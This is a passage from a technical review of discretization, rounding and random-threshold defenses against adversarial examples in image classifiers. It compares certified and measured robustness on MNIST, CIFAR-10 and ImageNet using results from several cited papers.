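4. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any prediction differs between the two images by at most √(D/2). The right label can lose that much, and a wrong label can gain that much. The margin, which is the probability of the right label minus that of the likeliest wrong one, therefore shrinks by at most √(2D).
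5. If D is less than half the square of the clean image's margin, the right label remains the likeliest. Running the defense many times and taking the most common answer will then almost certainly give the right label.

(The paper prints the final condition with the inequality reversed, but the surrounding text states it correctly.) Since a margin can't exceed 1, there is no certificate unless D is below 0.5.

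For MNIST, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. With noise alone and a budget of 0.1, the bound is 0.22 per pixel and 174 for the whole image, which is hundreds of times too large.

Discretization helps most with pixels close to a codeword. If the codewords are 0 and 1, noise turns a black pixel white with a probability of 0.04%, or 0.38% after an attacker has raised the pixel by 0.1. The divergence between these two distributions is about 0.0025, ninety times smaller than without discretization. Over 784 such pixels, the divergence still adds up to 1.9.

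Zhang and Liang therefore also tested a version that first shrinks the image. At a budget of 0.1, they shrink it to 7 by 7 pixels. If all 49 were black, the total would be 0.12, small enough for a certificate. With shrinking, the certified accuracy at every budget was higher than the measured accuracy of the undefended network, which was 12.0% at 0.1. Shrinking raised the defended network's certified accuracy but lowered its measured accuracy.

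The guarantee also weakens when the defense chooses codewords from the image itself, because the attacker can influence the choice, and Zhang and Liang's bound adds a term for this. With the 100 sampled pixels and the noise level they list for MNIST, the term would be 22 at a budget of 0.1, which rules out a certificate. They presumably fixed the codewords in advance for their own calculation, as their method allows.

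The ImageNet experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, five codewords per image, and a classifier with ordinary training. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of PGD, with each gradient averaged over 100 random draws.

| Defense | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to four levels per channel | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
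| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise and discretization | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

At 1/255 the noise accounts for the whole gain, but at 4/255 discretization more than doubles accuracy. A fixed set of eight colors worked less well than codewords chosen for each image, cutting accuracy at 4/255 from 30.5% to 15.9% in a test with a smooth version of the defense. The defense also lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 97.1% to 88.6% in a separate experiment with an adversarially trained classifier, half as much noise and ten codewords per image.

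The proved bound is far below these figures. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was above zero only for budgets below 0.1/255, a tenth of the smallest budget in the table. An 8-bit image file can't store a change smaller than 1/255, so the certificate doesn't cover any altered image that an attacker could save in that format.

The size of the images explains this. A 299 by 299 pixel image has 268,203 color values, so with noise alone the bound reaches 0.5 at a budget of only 0.06/255. Discretization cut the divergence to about a third, which raises that budget to about 0.11/255. It cut the divergence far more on MNIST, because most MNIST pixels are close to a codeword.

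The measured accuracies are also doubtful. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, point out that Zhang and Liang's attack used approximate gradients and may have been weaker than necessary. They didn't report a new attack on randomized discretization, but they did attack defenses that apply random sequences of image transformations. They restricted one such defense to differentiable transformations and tuned it to be as robust as possible. On Imagenette at 16/255, its accuracy was 70.79% under the standard attack for random defenses and 6.34% under theirs. Randomness alone can therefore make a weak defense look strong, even when the attacker has exact gradients. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered accuracy by only about four points.

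*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) studies a more closely related defense, which adds random noise and then rounds each color value. An attack combining BPDA with averaging over the randomness defeated this defense on ImageNet, but needed larger perturbations than against rounding alone. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues concluded in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most stochastic pre-processing defenses don't have enough randomness to withstand even standard PGD.

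### Exact verification with rounded inputs

Discreteness is more useful for verification when the whole network is discrete. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) verify networks whose neurons output 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. Every neuron before the final scores is then a counting rule, such as "output 1 if at least five of these nine conditions hold". This lets them express the search for an adversarial example as a set of logical conditions and give it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

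The pixels are the only part of such a network that isn't already discrete, and expressing arithmetic on them in logic is inefficient. Jia and Rinard therefore round each pixel, usually with a step of 2ε. An attacker can move a pixel anywhere within a range 2ε wide, which contains at most one rounding threshold unless there is one at each end. So nearly every pixel can take at most two levels, and one true-or-false variable is enough to describe it.

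A finer step needs more variables. With the 256 levels of an image file and a budget of 8/255, a color value can reach 17 levels, which takes 16 variables. If the level were the number of true variables, many assignments would describe the same level, and the solver would have to consider up to 65,536 assignments. Jia and Rinard avoid this with a thermometer code, which requires all the true variables to come before the false ones and so leaves exactly one assignment for each level. They use the code here to avoid checking the same input twice, not as a defense.

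The rounding isn't a defense either. With a budget of 0.3, a step of 0.6 puts the thresholds at 0.3 and 0.9, so an attacker can change the level of every white MNIST pixel. A single threshold at 0.5 would have kept those pixels at the same level.

Binary values also make the proofs more trustworthy, because counting ones and zeros involves no rounding errors. Verifiers for real-valued networks usually ignore the small rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard had already exploited these errors to build adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

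The table compares their larger binarized network with a real-valued network of the same shape. Verification times are averages per image.

| Dataset and budget | Binarized: clean | Binarized: PGD | Binarized: proved robust | Time | Real-valued: proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 0.11 s | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 0.12 s | 59.6% | 204 s |
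| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 0.18 s | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 0.18 s | 19.8% | 422 s |

The solver finished on every test image for the binarized network, so the proved figures are its exact robust accuracy. For the real-valued network, the verifier ran out of time on 24.1% of MNIST images at 0.3. A smaller real-valued network did better at 0.3, with 80.68% of images proved robust.

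Rounding the inputs accounts for only part of the speed. Jia and Rinard also had to train networks that were easy to verify, with few nonzero weights and low counting thresholds. On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, a penalty on high thresholds cut the average solving time from over 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while clean accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy is severe, and a network that is right on only 35% of clean images has little practical use.

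The exact figures are most useful for checking gradient attacks. PGD has to use substitute gradients on a binarized network, and on MNIST at 0.3 it missed adversarial examples for about 10% of the images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the choice of substitute made a large difference. Each row below is a separately trained network, attacked with the same substitute used to train it.

| Substitute gradient | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
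|---|---|---|
| Constant slope near the threshold, zero elsewhere | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Slope of an S-shaped curve | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| S-shaped curve with adjusted sharpness | 24.69% | 20.08% |

All three networks had nearly the same accuracy under PGD, although one was almost twice as robust as another. With the worst substitute, the measured accuracy was double the true accuracy. The solver establishes how many adversarial examples PGD missed for these networks, whereas researchers could only compare one attack with another for the thermometer networks.

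### Smoothing with random thresholds

Rounding can also support proofs for very large networks if the attacker's budget limits the ℓ₁ norm of the change to the image, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the color values. A budget of 4 would let an attacker change four color values from 0 to 1, or make smaller changes across the whole image that add up to 4.

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, round each pixel using a random threshold s, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2λ. The threshold splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the pixel takes the midpoint of the part it falls in. A pixel at 0.66 becomes 0.7 if s is 0.4, and 0.4 if s is 0.8. If s is above 1, there is no split, and the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original value. The defense runs the classifier with many sets of thresholds and averages the scores.

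If an attacker changes a pixel by δ, the rounded pixel changes only when the threshold lies between the old value and the new one, which has a probability of |δ|/(2λ). The probability that *any* pixel changes is at most the sum of these:

$$P(\text{rounded image changes}) \le \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}$$

The classifier's scores stay the same when no rounded pixel changes, so each average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can shift by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). If the leading class is ahead by d, the prediction can't change as long as ‖δ‖₁, the total change to the input, is less than dλ. This holds for any classifier, regardless of size.

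The proof uses the property that distinguishes thermometer codes from one-hot codes. Each threshold below 1 gives the classifier one bit of the pixel's thermometer code. A small change to the pixel alters few of those bits, so a randomly chosen bit is unlikely to change.

Discrete inputs also let the defense compute the average exactly. The bound adds up the probabilities for the separate pixels, so it holds even if their thresholds depend on each other. Levine and Feizi set all the thresholds from a single random number, adding a fixed offset for each pixel and wrapping around at 2λ. In an 8-bit image, a threshold's exact position between two neighboring levels has no effect, so the random number needs only 2λ × 255 possible values. At the highest noise level they tested, that is about 3,090 values, and the defense can run the classifier once for each. With independent thresholds, each of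 the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image would have about 3,090 choices, giving far too many combinations to check.

This shortcut doesn't work with ordinary additive noise. Suppose a defense adds the same random number to both pixels of a two-pixel image, and the classifier outputs "yes" if the first pixel is more than 0.4 brighter than the second. Whatever the random number, the output is always "yes" for the image (0.8, 0.2) and "no" for (0.6, 0.4). A total change of 0.4 therefore moves the average score from 1 to 0, which violates the bound.

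The previous best method, by Yang and colleagues, added independent uniform noise to each pixel and estimated the average from 100,000 random samples. Its certificates hold with 99.9% probability, whereas those of Levine and Feizi are exact. The table gives each method's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Total change allowed | Uniform noise | Random thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.09% | 72.25% |
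| 1 | 60.36% | 63.07% |
| 2 | 47.08% | 51.33% |
| 3 | 38.55% | 42.67% |
| 4 | 27.12% | 36.46% |

At the highest noise level, certifying an image took 0.41 seconds on average instead of 13.44. Levine and Feizi attribute the gains at moderate noise levels mainly to computing the average exactly. At high levels, they credit the simpler inputs, since a pixel that carries no information is always 0.5 instead of a random number the classifier must learn to ignore.

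The network that certifies 36.46% of images for a total change of 4 receives very little information about each image. Its λ is about 6.1, so about 92% of the thresholds are above 1 and the corresponding pixels are plain gray. It still classifies 54.96% of clean images correctly when it averages over all the thresholds.

These certificates offer almost no protection against the attacks on thermometer encoding. Changing every color value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a total change of 96. A certificate for a total change of 4 covers an attack on every color value only if the average change is at most 0.0013, a third of the smallest step that an image file can record.

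## What pixel statistics say about natural images

Rounding protects a pixel only when its value is farther from the nearest threshold than the attacker can move it, so the benefit of a codebook depends on how many pixels lie near its thresholds. Chen and colleagues measured this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used the results to argue that no codebook is likely to protect natural photographs.

### Where the pixel values lie

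Most MNIST pixels are black or nearly white. Very few lie in between, so a threshold at 0.5 has almost no pixels near it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots this two-peaked distribution and notes that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore hardly affects a classifier's accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 training images contain 51 million pixels in about four million distinct colors, roughly a quarter of the colors an 8-bit file can represent. Chen and colleagues plotted samples of these colors in three dimensions, one per channel, and saw no separate clusters. For each color, they also counted the training pixels within 8/255 of it in every channel. Many colors had only hundreds or a few thousand such neighbors, while the most crowded had 1,567,080. The crowded colors lie along the line of grays from black to white.

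The colors are very unevenly spread. The most crowded neighborhood covers at most 17³ = 4,913 colors, or 0.03% of the possible ones, but holds about 3% of the pixels. A codebook needs crowded regions with empty space between them for its thresholds, but the plots show no empty space. The frequency-based algorithm picks codewords along the gray line, where they represent strong colors poorly and many pixels lie near the thresholds between them.

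### Counting reachable outputs

Chen and colleagues turn this observation into a number for each image. The maximum norm lets an attacker change every pixel independently, so the number of different discretized images within reach is a product over pixels:

$$N(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} |C_i|, \qquad C_i = \{\, T(z) : \|z - x_i\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here T is the discretization, d is the number of pixels, and C_i is the set of codewords that pixel i can reach. If one pixel can reach two codewords, another can reach three, and the rest can't change, the image has six reachable outputs.

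In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels can switch between the two codewords, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, reachable outputs. (The paper prints 47 for the product, but 47 is the exponent.) The budget was presumably 0.3, because at 0.1 only 1.3% of images had more than 2³⁰ combinations. For the median CIFAR-10 image and a codebook of 300 colors, the number of reachable outputs is 300²⁷⁶, or about 2²²⁷¹. This means that each of the 1,024 pixels can reach between four and five codewords on average, not that 276 pixels can reach all 300.

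Using far fewer levels reduces the number of values an attack can change but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a defense rounds each color value to 0 or 1, and the values are evenly spread. A budget of 0.031 can flip every value within 0.031 of the threshold, which is 6.2% of the 3,072 values, or about 190, and each flip spans the full range between 0 and 1. That is four times as many flips as in the median MNIST image, at a tenth of the budget.

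| Images | Discretization | Budget | Reachable outputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two levels | 0.3 | 2⁴⁷ | Measured, median image |
| CIFAR-10 | Two levels per channel | 8/255 | 2¹⁹⁰ | Calculated for evenly spread values |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 colors | 8/255 | 2²²⁷¹ | Measured, median image |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 levels per channel | 8/255 | 2²⁸⁸⁰ | Calculated for evenly spread values |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 8/255 | About 2¹²⁵⁰⁰ | Calculated for evenly spread values |

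The row for 16 levels applies to the usual thermometer code as well as to rounding.

Rounding removes none of the attack on average when pixel values are evenly spread, because the values that flip move far enough to make up for those that don't. On the median MNIST image, it removes most of the attack. The 737 pixels that can't switch are close to black or white and can move by 0.3 in only one direction. If half of those moves help the attacker, the useful changes add up to about 125 without rounding. After rounding, only the 47 switchable pixels can change, and the total drops to about 24.

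### The argument against discretizing photographs

Chen and colleagues argue in three steps that the problem goes beyond the codebooks they tried:

1. A network with ordinary training is fragile, so images that it labels differently lie all around any given image, at tiny distances.
2. Discretization has to use small buckets to keep the network accurate, so the images within the attacker's budget fall into many different buckets.
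3. At least one of those buckets then very probably contains an image with a different label, and the attacker can move there.

Images of a single pixel can illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into m equal stripes that alternate between two classes, and the defense has k codewords. If m is much larger than k, each codeword covers many stripes of both classes, so accuracy is poor. If k is close to m, the codewords are so close together that an attacker can easily move a pixel from one to the next.

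Suppose there are ten stripes, pixels are evenly spread and the attacker's budget is 0.031. With ten codewords, one in the middle of each stripe, clean accuracy is 100%. But the attacker can push any pixel within 0.031 of one of the nine boundaries across it. That is 56% of pixels, so accuracy under attack is 44%. With two codewords, each covers five stripes and the best answer is right for three of them, so clean accuracy is only 60%. Few pixels are close enough to the one remaining boundary to be pushed across it, so accuracy under attack is 54%.

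This example proves less than it seems to, because its stripes are in the data. A pixel that crosses a boundary then truly belongs to the other class, so no classifier could withstand the attack, with or without a codebook. In the three-step argument, the stripes are the network's mistakes. Suppose the true classes lie below 0.4 and above 0.6, and a badly trained network also has a few thin stripes of wrong answers. Codewords at 0.25 and 0.75 would remove the problem completely if neither falls inside a wrong stripe, because the network would never receive any other value.

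The third step has the same gap. A bucket can be full of images that the network would misclassify, but this is harmless if the network classifies their discretized version correctly. With 2²²⁷¹ discretized images in reach, it seems likely that the network misclassifies at least one, but the argument doesn't prove it.

The number of reachable outputs can't settle the matter. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with no discretization faces about 2¹²⁵⁰⁰ possible altered versions of each image, and attackers have still found no misclassified version for about 44% of test images in the case of Mądry and colleagues' network. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give two problems that make the point exactly. In both, the pixel values are uniformly random, so the counts are identical. In one, the class depends on whether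 a single pixel exceeds 0.5, and an attacker with budget ε can change the answer for a fraction 2ε of images. In the other, the class depends on whether the average of all d pixels exceeds 0.5, and the fraction is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{4 d \varepsilon^2}$$

For 3,072 values and a budget of 0.031, these fractions are 6% and at least 91%.

The first step applies only to networks with ordinary training, not to one that has learned to give the right answer across the reachable outputs. The second step overstates how much accuracy depends on small buckets. After retraining, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 92.27% clean accuracy with eight levels per channel and 80.38% with two, compared with 95.01% without rounding. Robustness remained poor, with accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255 falling to 28.13% with eight levels and 46.44% with two.

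It is also doubtful that adversarial examples occupy tiny, scattered regions. Ding and colleagues point to earlier findings that these examples lie in certain directions from an image, which makes discretization less promising as a defense. An attacker who only has to push most pixels in the right direction doesn't need to hit any particular bucket, and when pixel values are evenly spread, rounded pixels move as far in that direction, on average, as unrounded ones. This is a stronger reason than the number of outputs to conclude that discretization won't make a fragile network robust on photographs.

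### Well-separated images

If different classes overlapped within the attacker's budget, no method could be robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked for such overlap by finding the closest training image with a different label for every image. The table gives the smallest distances they found, in the maximum norm. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

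| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few bad images. In SVHN, for example, they removed three of the 73,257 training images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture.

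If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a robust classifier provably exists. It measures the distance from its input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. After an attack with a budget smaller than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

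The classifier in the proof requires a complete list of the possible images in each class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. In their experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 93% accurate on attacked training images but only 43.51% accurate on attacked test images, and they conclude that current training methods generalize poorly.

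This finding is compatible with the absence of clusters in the CIFAR-10 colors because the two measurements concern different things. The maximum norm measures only the largest difference, so two images are 0.212 apart if one of their 3,072 color values differs by that much, even if all the others are identical. For a codebook to work, nearly every value must be far from the thresholds. For example, in a set of two-pixel images, the first pixel might be below 0.3 in all cats and above 0.7 in all dogs, while the second can have any value. The classes are then more than 0.4 apart, but the second pixel's values have no gap in which to place a threshold.

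Separation of whole images can even survive rounding. If an attacker can move two color values by ε each and bring them into the same bucket of width w, the values were at most 2ε + w apart. With 16 levels and a budget of 8/255, that is

$$0.063 + 0.0625 \approx 0.125$$

which is less than 0.212. No two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes therefore have a reachable output in common. The same holds for eight levels, where the sum is 0.188, but four levels give 0.313 and no guarantee. So a classifier that is perfectly robust on these images exists even after 16-level rounding, and the three-step argument can't be an impossibility theorem. But such a classifier exists without rounding too, so this is no reason to round.

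A network might still be unable to represent the classifier. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that a network with roughly N × d weights can robustly fit N well-separated training images of d dimensions. But to be robust on new images, it may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes. If the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the exponent depends on that smaller number. These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 is one of the bad cases, but they are consistent with networks being almost perfectly robust on training images and much less robust on test images.

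### Thresholds in MNIST networks

On MNIST, adversarial training finds the gap between black and white without any help. Mądry and colleagues examined their robust network and found that it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

which is zero until the pixel value reaches β/α and then rises in a straight line. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the image with different thresholds, and small changes to dark pixels disappear.

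Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, explain in theory why thresholding works so well for black and white pixels. They compare two artificial datasets, in each of which a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. In the first, the two classes have opposite average images, and Gaussian noise is added to every pixel. Any learning method then needs a number of examples for robustness that grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. In the second, every pixel has one of two values, and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first thresholds its input needs no more than for clean accuracy, because thresholding undoes the attack. A thresholding layer also greatly reduced the amount of data needed for robustness on real MNIST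 digits, though Schmidt and colleagues call MNIST a particularly easy case.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the robustness comes from thresholding alone. They trained a network in the ordinary way on images rounded to black and white, attacked it with many methods, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The table compares three limits on the attacker: the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the number of pixels changed.

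| Network | Clean | Largest change 0.3 | Euclidean length 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Rounding recovers most of the robustness that adversarial training gives against the usual attack. For both defended networks, the median image needed a change of 0.34 per pixel before an attack succeeded. But rounding gave no protection against changes limited by Euclidean norm, which can concentrate on the few pixels near the threshold.

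The 64% may be much too high. When Feng and colleagues ran Square Attack on a network retrained on two-color digits, its accuracy fell to 1.6%. Mądry and colleagues built the features of their robust network into another network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. The median digit still has 47 pixels that an attacker can flip, and nothing in ordinary training makes a network tolerate those flips. Rounding helps a little when combined with adversarial training. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), it raised accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3 from 89.72% to 91.14%.

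*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) finds that the learned thresholds make the loss behave like a step function, which hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks that use other distance measures. Schott and colleagues observed the same effect in Mądry and colleagues' network. For perturbations of Euclidean length 1.5, the network was 88% accurate under a multi-step gradient attack but 37% accurate under an attack that uses only the network's decisions. Training can therefore produce shattered gradients that nobody designed into the network.

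Thresholding can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* shows pairs of digits that people label differently but that become identical after rounding to black and white. The classifier confidently gives both digits in a pair the same label. It is robust by the usual measure to changes of up to about 0.5, but it should have labeled these digits differently.

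### Changing the pixels and keeping the pictures

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their pixel values, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Ding and colleagues therefore changed the pixel values within each dataset while keeping the pictures recognizable. They blurred MNIST digits to create more grays, and pushed CIFAR-10 color values toward 0 and 1 with the formula

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

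Raising the parameter p above 2 pushes pixel values toward 0 or 1. At p = 2 the image is unchanged. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16, and in the limit every value becomes 0 or 1. A separate network was trained on each version and attacked with perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST was also compared with a version that shows only the outlines of the clothes.

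| Images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
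| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

At p = 8, ordinary networks classify the altered CIFAR-10 images almost as accurately as the originals, but adversarially trained networks are 35 points more accurate under attack on the altered images. The effect on certified robustness is similar for MNIST, where the same method failed to certify 37.70% of the original digits but only 3.00% of the black and white ones.

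Ding and colleagues tested two explanations and found both incomplete. The first is that pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room. But when the researchers let the attack go below 0 and above 1, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images with only 0s and 1s fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second is that pushing values apart increases the distance between classes. The researchers reduced the contrast of black and white digits until the classes were as close together as in a blurred version, and accuracy under attack was still 98.6%, compared with 91.3% for the blurred digits.

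A gap in the pixel values fits these results better. The low-contrast digits still have only two pixel values, 0.82 apart, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push either one across the middle. The CIFAR-10 formula also creates a gap, because it moves the two middle 8-bit values, 127 and 128, to 0.469 and 0.531 at p = 4. A budget of 8/255 can barely move either of these to 0.5. At p = 8 the values become 0.375 and 0.625, which are much too far from 0.5 for that budget. From p = 4 onward, a network could therefore undo essentially every attack by thresholding at 0.5. This would leave only two levels per channel, which allow an accuracy of about 80%. The adversarially trained networks have almost exactly this clean accuracy at every p from 4 upward, so they probably learned to threshold.

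Fashion-MNIST has many grays and no such gap, and rounding fails on it. One version of Chen and colleagues' paper gives figures for this dataset that match those for MNIST, but another version gives plausible ones. In that version, using two codewords lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 71.53% to 66.52%, close to what Feng and colleagues found.

Ding and colleagues changed the images *before* the attack, so these experiments don't show that rounding photographs to two levels works as a defense. A defense has to round them after the attack. Because 127 and 128 are still neighbors during the attack, the attacker can choose which side of the threshold each pixel near the middle falls on. Chen and colleagues tested rounding after the attack with an adversarially retrained CIFAR-10 network and the same budget of 8/255. With two levels per channel, its clean accuracy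 was 78.35%, close to the 80.0% that Ding and colleagues measured on two-level images, but its accuracy under attack was 38.32%, compared with 79.7% in their experiment.
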